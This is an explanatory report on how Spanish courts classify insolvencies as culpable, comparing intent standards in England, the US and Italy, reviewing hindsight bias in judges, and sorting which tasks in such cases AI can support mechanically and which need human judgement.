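# AI and findings of intent in court: what it can support and what a human decides in fraudulent and culpable insolvency cases

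## What does a court decide when it calls an insolvency fraudulent or culpable?

Insolvency classification (in Spanish, *calificación del concurso*) is a court's ruling on why a debtor could not pay its debts. The insolvency is "culpable" if someone caused or worsened it through intent or gross negligence; otherwise, the court treats it as nobody's serious fault. Many legal systems have some version of this ruling. It depends on what a person meant, knew or carelessly ignored, which a judge has to infer from accounts, dates, contracts and testimony. AI systems can now read such material quickly and argue about it fluently. How much of the finding they can support, and what a human still has to decide, depends a good deal on what the finding consists of.

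Spain is a good main example because articles 441 to 464 of its consolidated Insolvency Act regulate the matter in detail (BOE, 2020).

### Insolvency and the people who handle it

Under article 2 of the Act, a debtor is insolvent when it cannot regularly pay the debts that have fallen due. It has two months from the day it knew or should have known this to ask the court to open insolvency proceedings. According to the preamble to the 2022 reform, in the BOE's *Ley 16/2022, de 5 de septiembre* (2022), the economic aim is for viable businesses to restructure their debts and carry on, and for others to sell what they own for the best price and pay their creditors in a fixed order. Among companies, about 90% of the cases that got beyond the first phase ended in liquidation.

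A commercial judge runs the proceedings and appoints an insolvency administrator. This professional supervises the directors or takes over from them, lists what the company owns and owes, and reports on why it failed.

In an invented example, a company with fourteen employees sold building supplies. It stopped paying its suppliers and filed for insolvency nine months later. Six weeks before filing, it sold its vans, which had a book value of 110,000 euros, to the director's brother for 40,000 euros. It also never filed its accounts for one of the last three years. The director says that the van money paid wages and that a bank had promised new credit.

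The dates and the price are easy to check, but it is much harder to know whether the director was moving vans to keep them from creditors or was a poor manager who kept hoping for too long.

### From the administrator's report to the hearing

The classification stage opens once the administrator has established what the company owns and owes. Creditors may already have emailed the administrator anything they think points to blame. Within fifteen days of presenting the inventory and the provisional list of creditors, the administrator must submit a reasoned and documented report that proposes classifying the insolvency as "fortuitous" or "culpable". A report that proposes "culpable" takes the form of a lawsuit. It names the people responsible and any accomplices, and it quantifies the damage. Creditors who sent in allegations may file their own report within the next ten days if they represent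 at least 5% of the debt or hold claims of more than a million euros.

Public prosecutors used to take part as well. Under the earlier Act, they received every administrator's report and could give an opinion on it (Campuzano, 2020, *La configuración de la sección de calificación del concurso de acreedores*). Under the current BOE text, they learn of the matter only if a report reveals a possible crime.

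If the administrator proposes "fortuitous" and no creditor files a report, article 450 requires the judge to close the file, and nobody can appeal. A court can therefore rule that nobody was seriously to blame without a judge weighing the facts. In those cases the administrator in effect makes the decision, so anything that influences the administrator's report, including software, also influences the outcome.

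When a report does include a request for a ruling of "culpable", the proceedings become adversarial. The debtor has ten days to answer. The other people named in the report have five days to appear and then ten to plead. A hearing should follow within two months, though the judge may cancel it if all the evidence is documentary. The two sides may agree on the financial consequences, subject to the judge's approval. If nobody opposes the report, the judge gives judgment within five days, and any party may appeal.

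Campuzano cites a 2010 judgment of a commercial court in Alicante, according to which a court classifying an insolvency asks only whether particular facts fit one of the grounds in the Act. It does not inquire generally into how the debtor ran its business. She also reports that in 2018 the Supreme Court found no conflict between its own case law and a judgment that limited the ruling to grounds pleaded by the administrator or the prosecutor. For the building-supplies company, then, the argument would be about the late filing, the missing accounts and the vans. Whether it should have opened a second warehouse would matter only if someone could tie that choice to a statutory ground.

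### What follows from the ruling

A judgment that an insolvency is culpable must state the cause or causes on which it rests and name the people it affects. In a company, these may be directors, liquidators, general managers, or anyone who held such a post in the two years before the proceedings opened. People who ran the company without the title may also be named, but the judge must give specific reasons for treating them as directors.

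Those people may not manage anyone else's property, or represent anyone, for between two and fifteen years. The judge sets the length of this disqualification based on the gravity of the facts, the harm to the estate and any earlier culpable rulings against the same person. They also lose any claims they had as creditors, must return what they wrongly took, and must pay damages. The brother who bought the vans could be an accomplice, meaning someone who helped with intent or gross negligence. Accomplices face the same consequences except the disqualification.

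The largest sum is often likely to be the shortfall, the amount by which creditors' claims exceed the company's assets. Under article 456, if the company has gone into liquidation, the judge may order some or all of the responsible managers to cover all or part of the shortfall, but only to the extent that their culpable conduct created or aggravated the insolvency. Campuzano notes that the Supreme Court, in a judgment of January 2015, treated this liability as compensation, following a reform of 2014. Causation therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the company owes 900,000 euros and has assets of 300,000, leaving a shortfall of 600,000. The van sale can account for at most 70,000 of that, and less if the vans were worth less than their book value. The late filing may account for more, because debts kept growing for seven months after the deadline. To say how much more, someone has to estimate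 what the company would have owed if it had filed on time.

Campuzano gives two reasons for such sanctions besides getting money back for creditors. They deter other managers, and they keep people who have proved unfit away from other people's property.

### Intent and gross negligence

The whole ruling depends on whether there was intent (*dolo*) or gross negligence (*culpa grave*). Tirant's *La calificación del concurso de acreedores*, a practitioners' guide, points out that the Act defines neither term, and gives both their usual meanings. Intent requires awareness and will, while gross negligence requires careless or imprudent management that is more serious than slight fault.

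In most legal systems, a person acts with intent if they aim at a result or know that it will follow. The exact threshold differs, and some laws also count a person who foresees a likely harm and accepts it. Gross negligence is generally a serious departure from the care that the person owed, and it does not require proof that the person wanted the harm. Ordinary carelessness falls below both. According to Campuzano, an insolvency that a director caused by slight or moderate fault is not culpable, however much the creditors lost.

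Article 442 joins intent and gross negligence with "or", so a ruling of "culpable" can rest on either. In the van example, the director may have known that the company was finished and wanted the vans to stay in the family, which is intent. Or he may have believed the bank's promise but never got it in writing, never had the vans valued and took the first offer because wages were due on Friday. A judge could well call that gross negligence. The judge can rule the insolvency culpable without choosing between these accounts, as long as the evidence excludes anything milder. If the bank really had committed itself, 40,000 was a fair price for worn-out vans and the wages were paid from it, the sale looks like a decent attempt to keep the business alive.

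When a Spanish court decides whether to label an insolvency culpable, the boundary between ordinary and gross negligence matters most. The boundary between gross negligence and intent still affects how long a disqualification lasts, because it bears on the gravity of the facts, and it may matter far more in a criminal court. Legal rules help the judge with both boundaries. Some conduct makes an insolvency culpable whatever the explanation, and other conduct, such as late filing, requires the director to disprove fault.

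### Three classes and two

Older laws separated intent from negligence by dividing insolvency into three classes: fortuitous, caused by misfortune; culpable, caused by negligence; and fraudulent, caused by deceit. Valderrama Velandia (2025), in *Universalidad o par conditio creditorum ante la tecnología disruptiva*, lists conduct that belonged in the third class, such as making off with assets or concealing relevant information. He presents the threefold scheme as the current law of the Iberian region, but it is out of date for Spain, where article 441 has only "fortuitous" and "culpable". Campuzano traces the change to a break with the subject's criminal origins, when lawyers started from the suspicion that anyone who goes bankrupt is committing fraud.

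Some other countries still use the three classes. Ecuador's general procedural code of 2015 distinguishes fortuitous, culpable and fraudulent insolvency. Turkish law separates ordinary, negligent and fraudulent bankruptcy, and treats the last two as crimes, with prison terms of up to one year for negligence and three to eight years for fraud. The word "culpable" needs care in translation because in Ecuador it refers to imprudence as distinct from fraud, while in Spain it covers both.

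England, the United States and Italy classify fraudulent and culpable insolvencies in yet other ways. The rules below come from England's Insolvency Act 1986 and related statutes on companies and directors, the US Bankruptcy Code, and Italy's Code of Business Crisis and Insolvency, which replaced a 1942 law.

| Country and rule | Mental state | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Spain: culpable insolvency | Intent or gross negligence | Civil: disqualification for 2 to 15 years, loss of claims, damages, liability for the shortfall |
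| England: fraudulent trading | Intent to defraud creditors, or another fraudulent purpose | Civil: payment into the company's assets, disqualification for up to 15 years. A parallel crime carries up to 10 years in prison |
| England: wrongful trading | The director knew, or should have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration | Civil: payment into the company's assets, disqualification for up to 15 years |
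| United States: refusal of discharge | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor | Civil: an individual debtor stays liable for the unpaid debts |
| United States: transfer with actual fraud | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor | Civil: the trustee recovers the property or its value |
| Italy: fraudulent bankruptcy | Intent | Criminal: 3 to 10 years in prison |
| Italy: simple bankruptcy | Negligence is enough, and for some acts it must be serious | Criminal: 6 months to 2 years in prison |

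Each legal system would treat the van sale differently. An English liquidator with weak evidence of dishonesty could leave fraud aside and argue that any sensible director would have foreseen the insolvency. An American trustee could try to recover the vans by proving actual fraud or, without proving intent, by showing that the company was insolvent and received too little for them. In Italy, the choice between intent and negligence can decide whether the director faces a maximum of two years in prison or ten. Confusing the two, whether a judge or a program does it, has much more serious consequences there than in a Spanish classification.

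### The civil ruling and the criminal trial

The Spanish ruling is civil and, under article 462, does not bind the criminal courts, so a director who loses the classification case may still be acquitted. If a classification report indicates a possible crime, the judge informs the prosecutor, who decides whether there is a case to bring.

Classification is clearly separate from criminal proceedings in law, but a little less clearly in substance. Campuzano discusses a Supreme Court judgment of May 2019, which arose from a bank's claim that journalists had damaged its honour. The court remarked that classification, though not a criminal process, has a punitive side, and that some of its grounds may also be crimes. In the insolvency behind that dispute, the administrator accused a director of draining a company through cash withdrawals and bearer cheques, and a criminal case over the same events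 was under way.

The crimes have their own elements, however. Article 260 of the Penal Code, which Valderrama Velandia quotes, punishes an insolvent debtor who favours one creditor without economic justification, for instance by paying a debt that is not yet due. The penalty is six months to three years in prison, or a fine. Selling the vans cheaply does not in itself fit that description, but using the proceeds to repay the brother early might.

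### How few cases get this far

According to the Banco de España, debtors and creditors filed 74,739 insolvency cases in Spain in 2025, and 89% of them concerned individuals without a business. The Colegio de Registradores' *Estadística del Procedimiento Concursal 1er Trimestre 2026* (2026) lists 85.4% of cases in the first quarter of 2026 as "without assets", which in law includes debtors whose free assets would not cover the cost of the proceedings. In these cases, the judge normally opens the proceedings without appointing an administrator. Creditors with at least 5% of the debt then have fifteen days to ask for one to report on whether there are signs of culpable conduct, and they have to pay for the report themselves.

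Very small firms have a separate track, open to those with fewer than ten employees and either a turnover below 700,000 euros or debts below 350,000 (van Hemmen, 2025, *Estadística Concursal Anuario 2025*). On that track, the court classifies the insolvency only if the administrator, creditors with a tenth of the debt or partners who are personally liable ask for it, though any creditor may ask if the debtor's papers are false or seriously inaccurate. The median insolvent company in the yearbook has five employees and debts of 282,189 euros, so it would qualify. The building-supplies company has fourteen employees, so it would not, and it has enough stock left to pay for ordinary proceedings. Companies that end with a full judgment on fault are thus a small group, selected partly because somebody thought they were worth the expense.

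### Support and decision

Decision support is output that a human decision-maker may use, test or ignore before deciding. An automated decision is an outcome with legal effect that no human has considered on its merits, even if a human signed it. Valderrama Velandia makes much the same distinction, and reports that in 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced a judge who consulted it after reaching a decision. In the building-supplies case, a program might calculate the seven months' delay, flag the van sale and draft an argument for gross negligence. This is decision support if the judge then weighs what the director says about the wages and the bank, but an automated decision if the judge signs the draft without doing so.

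## How do courts establish what a person intended?

Courts infer what a person intended from what that person did and knew at the time. Direct evidence of intent is rare, and a director who has stripped a company of its assets usually has an innocent explanation ready.

A Spanish case shows how the inference works. In September 2005 the sole owner and director of a company, Nartex, borrowed 300,000 euros from a bank in his own name and put the money into Nartex as new capital. The same day, the company placed it in an investment fund, which secured his loan. In March 2008, a year before Nartex entered insolvency proceedings, he could not repay the bank. He reduced the company's capital by 296,700 euros, cashed in the fund and paid off his own debt. He never entered the reduction in the commercial register, so creditors had no chance to oppose it.

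A lower court disqualified him for two years and ordered him to pay 296,700 euros. He appealed, arguing that he had gained nothing and that fraud required an intention to take assets away from creditors. The Tribunal Supremo, in *STS 1228/2014* (2014), dismissed the appeal. The judges thought the facts were enough to show that he knew he was harming creditors. They reasoned that nobody could demand further proof, because it would have to come from inside his mind.

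This leaves much to the individual judge. Legislatures have responded by deciding parts of the inference in advance, as Spain's Insolvency Act does in three layers.

### The general clause, the conclusive rules and the rebuttable presumptions

Article 442 is the general clause. Whoever relies on it alone has to prove, without the help of any presumption, that the debtor or the people who ran the company acted with intent or gross negligence, and that this caused or worsened the insolvency. Lawyers call a provision like this a standard because it leaves the judge to settle its content in each case, whereas a rule fixes the outcome in advance from stated facts.

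Article 443 contains conclusive rules. In the BOE text, an insolvency is culpable "in any event" (*en todo caso*) in six situations:

- The debtor made off with assets, or did something to obstruct a seizure that a creditor had begun or would foreseeably begin.
- Assets left the estate "fraudulently" in the two years before the proceedings opened.
- The debtor carried out a legal act designed to simulate a fictitious financial position.
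- The debtor gave the court false documents or seriously inaccurate ones.
- The debtor substantially failed to keep accounts, kept two sets, or committed an irregularity "relevant" to understanding its finances.
- The debtor was to blame for breaking a repayment agreement with its creditors, and the court ordered liquidation on its own initiative.

Article 444 contains rebuttable presumptions, which treat an insolvency as culpable unless someone proves the contrary. They cover late filing, failure to cooperate with the judge and the administrator, and failure to draw up, audit or file the annual accounts in any of the last three years. They also cover missing a creditors' meeting if the debtor's attendance would have decided whether the creditors accepted a repayment agreement.

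A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden of proof, sometimes on more than one point. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 787/2022* (2022), missing accounts create a presumption that the director acted with intent or gross negligence, and also that the omission caused or worsened the insolvency. Article 444 opens with the same words for all its cases, so late filing creates both presumptions too. A director can therefore escape by disproving either one. Tirant describes a narrower defence, in which the director shows that he complied or that outside causes made compliance materially impossible. A director who simply forgot to file has no defence in Tirant's terms, but under the court's reading he could still show that the omission neither caused nor worsened the insolvency.

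### Does article 443 presume anything?

Spanish lawyers often call the six situations in article 443 presumptions *iuris et de iure*, which means that no evidence can rebut them. In one case in the legal database Civil-Mercantil, an administrator used that label in October 2021 for serious inaccuracies in the filing documents and serious accounting irregularities. He also pleaded late filing, but as an ordinary presumption.

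Whether article 443 contains presumptions is open to question. With a presumption, a court moves from a proved fact to an unproved one, for example from missing accounts to negligence. If the director may not contest the second fact, it is hard to see how the court has found it. On this view, article 443 simply defines certain conduct as culpable. The Act's headings support this view, since article 443 is called "special cases" and only article 444 is called "presumptions of culpability". A doctoral thesis from Madrid, *Las llamadas presunciones de culpabilidad en la calificación del concurso de acreedores* (2024), examines whether even article 444 contains true presumptions and proposes a test for what counts as one.

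A ruling in Civil-Mercantil takes an intermediate position. The words "in any event" rule out a defence based on the absence of intent or gross negligence, because the listed conduct already involves gross negligence. The legislature has in effect decided for all cases that anyone who keeps double books, for example, is at least grossly negligent.

A director who kept double books and says he meant no harm loses on any of these readings, but they differ on what the court has found out about him. If article 443 is a definition, a judge who finds double books has established nothing about what the director intended. Nor does anyone have to show that the double books caused the insolvency. Article 442 is about a harm and who was to blame for it, whereas most of article 443 is about conduct alone.

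The definition reading seems better for double books and false documents. It works badly for assets that left "fraudulently", because that word means the administrator still has to prove a state of mind.

### Rules with a judgement inside them

Tirant similarly argues that none of the article's six situations operates automatically, because a judge must first decide whether what the debtor did deserves the statutory description. If it does, the judge must rule the insolvency "culpable".

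In the Nartex judgment, the Tribunal Supremo interpreted "fraudulently" using the Civil Code's rule on undoing transactions that defraud creditors. Fraud in this sense requires only that the debtor knew of the harm or should have known of it, even if they did not wish to harm anyone. A court may infer this knowledge from conclusive facts, unless someone proves exceptional circumstances that rule it out.

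The Nartex director had such an argument. The fund was already security for his loan, so the bank could have taken it anyway. The judges answered that if the bank had done so, the company would have had a claim against him for the money. By paying his debt directly, he deprived the creditors of both the fund and that claim. To reach this conclusion, the judges had to work out what would have happened if the bank had taken the fund, which no list of dates and amounts would show.

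The word "relevant" raises a similar problem for accounts. In another Civil-Mercantil case, a company had booked "supposed credits" that made it look more solvent than it was, and the court treated this as a relevant irregularity. The Act sets no percentage, so the court has to decide whether an error is relevant. An error of 30,000 euros could be trivial in one company and hide the insolvency of another. The court has to make the same kind of decision about the terms "seriously" inaccurate, "substantially" failed and "foreseeably" begin.

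### The building-supplies company under each layer

The company from the earlier example did three things that the Act treats differently: it filed seven months late, left one year's accounts unfiled, and sold vans with a book value of 110,000 euros to the director's brother for 40,000.

| Fact | What the law presumes | What the director can try to prove | What the judge still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
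| Late filing (article 444) | Intent or gross negligence, and causation | The company became insolvent later, he was not seriously at fault, or the delay did not worsen the insolvency | When he should have known; whether the bank's promise justified waiting; whether waiting made things worse |
| Unfiled accounts (article 444) | Intent or gross negligence, and causation | The omission did no harm, or he was not seriously at fault | Whether the company kept proper books at all |
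| Van sale (article 443) | Nothing, until the administrator proves that the vans left "fraudulently"; then no defence remains | The price was fair, or he had no reason to think creditors would lose | What the vans were worth; what he knew or should have known |
| Any of these (article 442) | Nothing | He need not prove anything, but can answer the administrator's evidence | How far he fell below proper care, and what harm followed |

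Whether the director filed late depends on when the two-month period began, which is the day he knew or should have known that the company could not regularly pay its debts. If that was the day it stopped paying suppliers, he is seven months late. To show that he filed on time, he would have to persuade the judge that he had no reason to see the insolvency until seven months after the payments stopped. That will be difficult with fourteen employees and a series of unpaid invoices. His better argument is probably that the bank's promise made waiting excusable. An email from the bank with an amount and a date would help him much more than his memory of a phone call. It would be harder to show that the delay did no harm, because the debts kept growing during it.

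A director who has not filed the company's accounts has to prove that this did not cause the insolvency. One unfiled year rarely ruins a company, but if he says nothing, the presumption stands and the insolvency is culpable. He might show that suppliers gave credit because of long acquaintance and never looked at the register. The administrator may reply that the accounts are missing because nobody kept any. If the judge agrees and thinks the failure substantial, article 443 applies instead of article 444, and the director's explanations no longer count.

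The van sale took place within the two years, so the remaining question is whether it was fraudulent. If a valuer says the vans would have fetched 45,000 euros, the creditors lost 5,000 and fraud is hard to see. If the valuer says 95,000, they lost 55,000, and he sold to his brother more than seven months after the company stopped paying suppliers. He needed cash for wages, but that doesn't explain why he accepted 40,000. However, he did not spend the money on himself, as the Nartex director did, and a buyer who can pay by Friday usually wants a discount. A judge could reasonably decide either way, at least until there is evidence of whether he offered the vans to anyone else. If suppliers had already threatened to enforce their debts, the administrator could also argue that the sale obstructed a foreseeable seizure.

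An administrator with limited time will prefer to rely on the late filing and the accounts, because the director bears the burden of proof on both. The court may then rule the insolvency culpable without finding out why the brother got the vans. Those grounds are enough for that ruling, but they are a poor basis for calling the director a fraudster, and other proceedings should not use the ruling for that purpose.

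### American badges of fraud

For transactions like the van sale, American law lists warning signs called badges of fraud. These are circumstances, such as a cheap sale to a relative, from which a court may infer intent to defraud. Section 4(b) of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law for US states drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, lists eleven of them. They help a court decide whether a debtor transferred property with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. If so, creditors can have the transfer undone.

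Four of the eleven factors go back to an English case of 1601: the debtor kept control of the property, hid the transfer, had already been sued or threatened with a lawsuit, or gave away nearly everything. The modern list adds others, including a transfer to an insider, an inadequate price, insolvency at the time, and a large new debt shortly before or after the transfer.

A court may consider the eleven badges of fraud "among other factors", with no formula for combining them, and the creditor has to prove intent on the balance of probabilities. In its official comments, the Commission states that proof of one or more badges creates no presumption, and that courts should also weigh evidence against intent. A transfer to a relative is not enough by itself, but it calls for close scrutiny of the other circumstances.

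The cases in those comments show how courts weigh the badges of fraud. In 1955 a court upheld a daughter's transfer of all her assets to her mother because the mother had paid in full and taken possession. In 1946 another court upheld a father's transfer to his son at a low price because the price was not grossly low and there was no other badge. In 1964 a Texas court undid a transfer to a family member of everything creditors could have reached, made at a low price while a lawsuit was pending.

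Courts give more weight to several badges of fraud than to one. McLane Middleton's *May I See Your Badge(s)?*, a law firm's guide, quotes a federal decision that a single badge raises "mere suspicion" but several together can be conclusive unless there is clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. Another decision in the same guide permits the inference of intent but does not require it. California's jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 4201* (2006), is milder still, describing the factors as evidence that "may suggest" intent.

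The van sale would show at least three badges of fraud: a close relative, a price far below book value and an insolvent seller. An unpaid supplier's threat to sue would be a fourth. A program could count these in seconds, but an American court would still have to ask about the market value and the wages. It would also want to know who drove the vans afterwards. If the vans went on delivering the company's cement, the sale would begin to look like a pretence.

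"Intent" also has a special meaning here. In *Shapiro v. Wilgus* (1932), the US Supreme Court undid a transfer although it accepted that the debtor believed his plan was fair and lawful. He intended to hold off his creditors, and the law did not allow him to do it that way. The Commission describes "hinder, delay, or defraud" as a single term of art, which need not involve fraud in the ordinary sense.

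### The English test of dishonesty

English courts decide whether someone acted dishonestly in two steps. They first establish what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then decide whether the conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The UK Supreme Court set out this test in the leading case, *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* (2017), in which a professional gambler sued a casino for his winnings at baccarat.

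HSF Kramer's *UK Supreme Court considers test for dishonesty in criminal cases* (2017) describes the court's example of a visitor from a country with free public transport who takes an English bus without paying. Given his belief that the bus is free, he is not dishonest. An older criminal test also required the defendant to realise that others would think him dishonest. According to its summary of the judgment, the UK Supreme Court dropped that requirement and applied the same test in civil and criminal cases.

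The belief must be genuine but need not be reasonable, though a judge may treat its unreasonableness as evidence that the person never held it. Mondaq's *Dishonesty at the cutting edge* quotes a judgment describing that evidence as "often in practice determinative".

If the building-supplies director believed that the bank would lend, he was not dishonest in continuing to trade, however foolish the belief. The more foolish it was, though, the less likely a judge is to accept that he held it. But if he knew that the vans were worth 95,000 euros and thought it right to put family before suppliers, his own moral opinion would not prevent a finding of dishonesty.

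Under the Nartex judgment, by contrast, a debtor who should have known of the harm may have acted "fraudulently". A confused but sincere director could therefore meet the Spanish test for fraud and still count as honest in England, where the liquidator would have to rely on wrongful trading instead. Anyone who uses a finding of "fraud" from one country in the other, or trains a program on findings from both, needs to know which mental state the court meant.

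### Telling knowledge from recklessness

All these devices assume that people can recognise a state of mind from the evidence. American researchers have tested this assumption using the categories in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that strongly influences US criminal law. The Code classes a guilty state of mind as purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Roughly, a person acts knowingly if they are practically certain that harm will follow, and recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway.

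In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) asked ordinary people to read scenarios in which someone causes harm, classify that person's mental state and set a punishment. According to Vanderbilt University (2011), people were reasonably good at two of the distinctions between mental states but generally missed the one between knowledge and recklessness, which risks sentences that are too lenient or too harsh.

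There is some disagreement about why jurors struggle to distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. Verdict's *Why Can't Jurors Distinguish Knowing From Reckless Misconduct* (2012) attributes the problem to ambiguity in the criminal law rather than to the way jurors think. Ginther and Shen later got better results in *Decoding Guilty Minds*. With little or no training, Americans eligible for jury service applied the four categories largely as the code assumes. But they still tended to consider recklessness enough for punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge.

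The later result is a reason not to conclude that people cannot do this. But both studies concern lay people and criminal law, and neither measures how often Spanish commercial judges get it wrong. Measuring accuracy in real cases is also a problem. An experimenter can decide what mental state a fictional character has, but in the van case nobody has the answer to check a finding against, and an appeal replaces one inference with another.

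The confusion would matter less in a Spanish classification, where gross negligence is enough, than in an Italian criminal court.

Specialist judges might do better than jurors. In *Inside the Bankruptcy Judge's Mind* (2006), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich studied US bankruptcy judges to see whether specialisation improves judging. They gave the judges hypothetical cases designed to trigger common mental shortcuts that lead to poor decisions (described in a companion paper, *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges*, 2007). The judges resisted some of the shortcuts, but not all of them. This is modest support for leaving insolvency cases to specialists, but it is not direct evidence about findings of intent, because resisting a shortcut in a hypothetical case is a different skill from judging a director's motives.

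### Judging a failure after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Both are a particular risk in insolvency cases, because the company has always failed by the time a judge looks at the director's decisions.

Bigus and Georgiou review earlier experiments on negligence in which people who knew about a bad outcome found it more foreseeable, and the defendant more negligent, than people who did not know. The effect grows with the severity of the outcome. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes the evidence on professional judges as sparse and inconsistent, and reports an experiment in which hindsight biased judges' findings of negligence in a criminal case.

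*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) is the closest study to insolvency classification. Legal professionals, including judges and lawyers, evaluated the conduct of directors in a bankruptcy. Knowing the outcome affected how they rated the quality of the directors' decisions and how foreseeable they thought the failure was. The bias was larger among those who believed more strongly in free will, a belief that has no bearing on what a director could have foreseen.

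Hindsight probably does not affect the three layers of Spanish law equally. A judge deciding whether a document is false has little need to ask what anyone could have foreseen, because the company's later collapse has no bearing on whether the document was false. Gross negligence under article 442 depends heavily on foresight. Late filing is somewhere in between, because the months can be counted but the starting point depends on when the director "should have known". Nine months of unpaid invoices look like an obvious warning to a judge who knows the company collapsed, but a director who had already survived two bad winters may have thought this was another one. Judges cannot forget the collapse, but they can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking what the accounts and the bank's messages showed on each date.

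In experiments on business failure, irrelevant details about a director's moral character changed what people concluded about the director's state of mind. A judge who has just heard that the director sold the vans cheaply to a brother may therefore take a harsher view of the late filing, even though the sale doesn't show when the director should have known that the company was insolvent.

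## Which parts of the work are mechanical and which need judgement?

Classifying an insolvency involves many smaller tasks. In the building-supplies case, somebody has to count the months of delay, check the register for the missing accounts, value the vans and decide whether the director believed the bank. A program can count the months, and there is little reason to object to that, but fewer people would let it decide what the director believed. Legal theorists and judges have proposed several ways to separate mechanical tasks from those that need judgement, though none quite fits insolvency on its own.

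### Rules and standards

Spain's two-month limit for filing is a rule that anyone can apply with the same result once the starting day is certain. Because gross negligence is a standard, the court has to work out afterwards what it required of the particular director.

Rules are easy to apply, and directors can plan with them in mind, but rules fit individual cases badly. A director who files a day late because he was in hospital has missed the deadline, while one who files a day early after deliberately running down the stock has met it. A standard lets the court treat the two differently, but somebody has to examine each case, and two careful judges may disagree.

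A program can apply a rule just by following it, but to apply a standard it has to make an evaluation that the legislature never wrote down, usually by imitating earlier judges' decisions.

Many rules in the Act contain a standard that needs judgement, such as "should have known" in the filing limit, so sorting the articles into two groups doesn't separate the mechanical work from the judgement.

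### Hart's core and penumbra

Even a plain rule contains words that somebody has to match to facts. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes count. Hart concluded that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, and that around this core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others.

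Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the dispute is about whether the rule covers the case. The facts do not come labelled, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", as Hart put it. He thought such a decision could still be rational, but that its soundness seemed to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

The term "accounts" also has clear and borderline cases. A company that never recorded a transaction has clearly failed to keep accounts, but it is debatable whether one that kept its invoices in a shoebox and a running total in a spreadsheet has. If a program reports "no accounts" for the second company, that output resolves a legal question, and the person reading it may take it for a fact.

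*Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used an example to challenge the idea that language alone determines even the core. Fuller imagined a group that wanted to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without considering the rule's purpose. He presumably had little disagreement about the penumbra.

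A program that counts days will nearly always be right about whether a director met the filing deadline, but rare cases need judgement. Suppose a director filed within the two months but sent the papers to a court without jurisdiction, which took ten weeks to return them. The records of the right court show a late filing. A judge who thinks the deadline exists to stop debts from growing unseen might still treat him as on time, since he had told a court everything. The director needs some way to show that his case is an exception.

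### Vos's spectrum

In his Oxford lecture *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, described a spectrum of decisions that machines can take or help with, or soon will.

Vos put broadly mechanical decisions at one end, such as the amount of a pension or benefit, personal injury damages and loss of earnings. He thought people might become fairly relaxed about machines making these decisions because the algorithms would be fairly transparent, especially if people could appeal to a human judge. He put decisions that depend on human empathy at the other end, such as whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off life support, or how far emotional distress should reduce a sentence. Complex legal advice and most judgments lie in between. Vos saw a practical problem here, because a judge who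 needs days or weeks to check a judgment that a machine wrote in minutes may end up having to accept it.

He thought three considerations should determine where on the spectrum AI may advise or decide: people's confidence in the technology, the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental rights. He admitted that a simple line is hard to draw, because nobody can easily say when a decision involves empathy, or whether empathy is the only reason to want a human. Even a mechanical award can distress an injured pedestrian who expected more.

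The spectrum is useful, but even the tasks at its mechanical end need some judgement. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, agreed with a French report that assessing injury damages is largely an algorithmic exercise once a machine has every relevant recent judgment, though he would want people's informed consent before a machine decides. That seems right for calculating the sum, but somebody still has to decide how badly the person is hurt and what they would have earned without the accident. Similarly, the shortfall in an insolvency is easy to calculate, but it is hard to establish what caused it.

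Empathy is also an imperfect guide to which parts of a finding of intent need judgement. When a judge decides whether a builders' merchant believed what his bank told him, it helps to imagine how a worried man would understand a friendly phone call. But the judge mostly has to weigh emails, dates and a witness's evidence, which is difficult for reasons that have little to do with empathy.

### Four tests for any task

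The tasks in a single insolvency case range from mechanical work to judgement, so it makes more sense to sort the tasks than the case. The four tests below are this report's own synthesis of the ideas above, and no court or legislature has adopted them as a set.

1. **Is the input a recorded fact?** A bank statement or a register entry qualifies. A belief does not, and neither does an estimate of what would have happened.
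2. **Does the rule fix the outcome?** It does if everyone who accepts the input must reach the same result.
3. **Could a reasonable person contest the result with an explanation?** This covers Hart's debatable cases and Fuller's truck, where the input is correct and the result may still be wrong.
4. **Does the result blame someone or take away a right?** If so, an error does more harm, and the person affected has a stronger claim to an answer from somebody responsible.

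A task is mechanical if the answer is yes to the tests on facts and rules and no to the test on explanations. The test on blame is separate, because even an entirely mechanical task can have serious consequences for someone.

| Task | Recorded fact? | Rule fixes outcome? | Open to explanation? | Blame or loss of a right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the days from the first default to the filing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mechanical |
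| Check whether the annual accounts are in the register | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Not yet, but it triggers a presumption | Mechanical |
| Check whether a creditor holds 5% of the debt | Mostly | Yes | Only if a claim is in dispute | It can bar the creditor's report | Mechanical, with a check |
| Cancel a responsible director's own claims after the ruling | Yes | Yes | No, the argument came earlier | Yes | Mechanical, but serious |
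| Fix the date on which insolvency began | Partly | No | Yes | Not by itself | Looks mechanical, needs judgement |
| Value the vans on the day of the sale | Partly | No | Yes | Not by itself | Expert judgement |
| Decide whether an accounting error is "relevant" | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Judgement |
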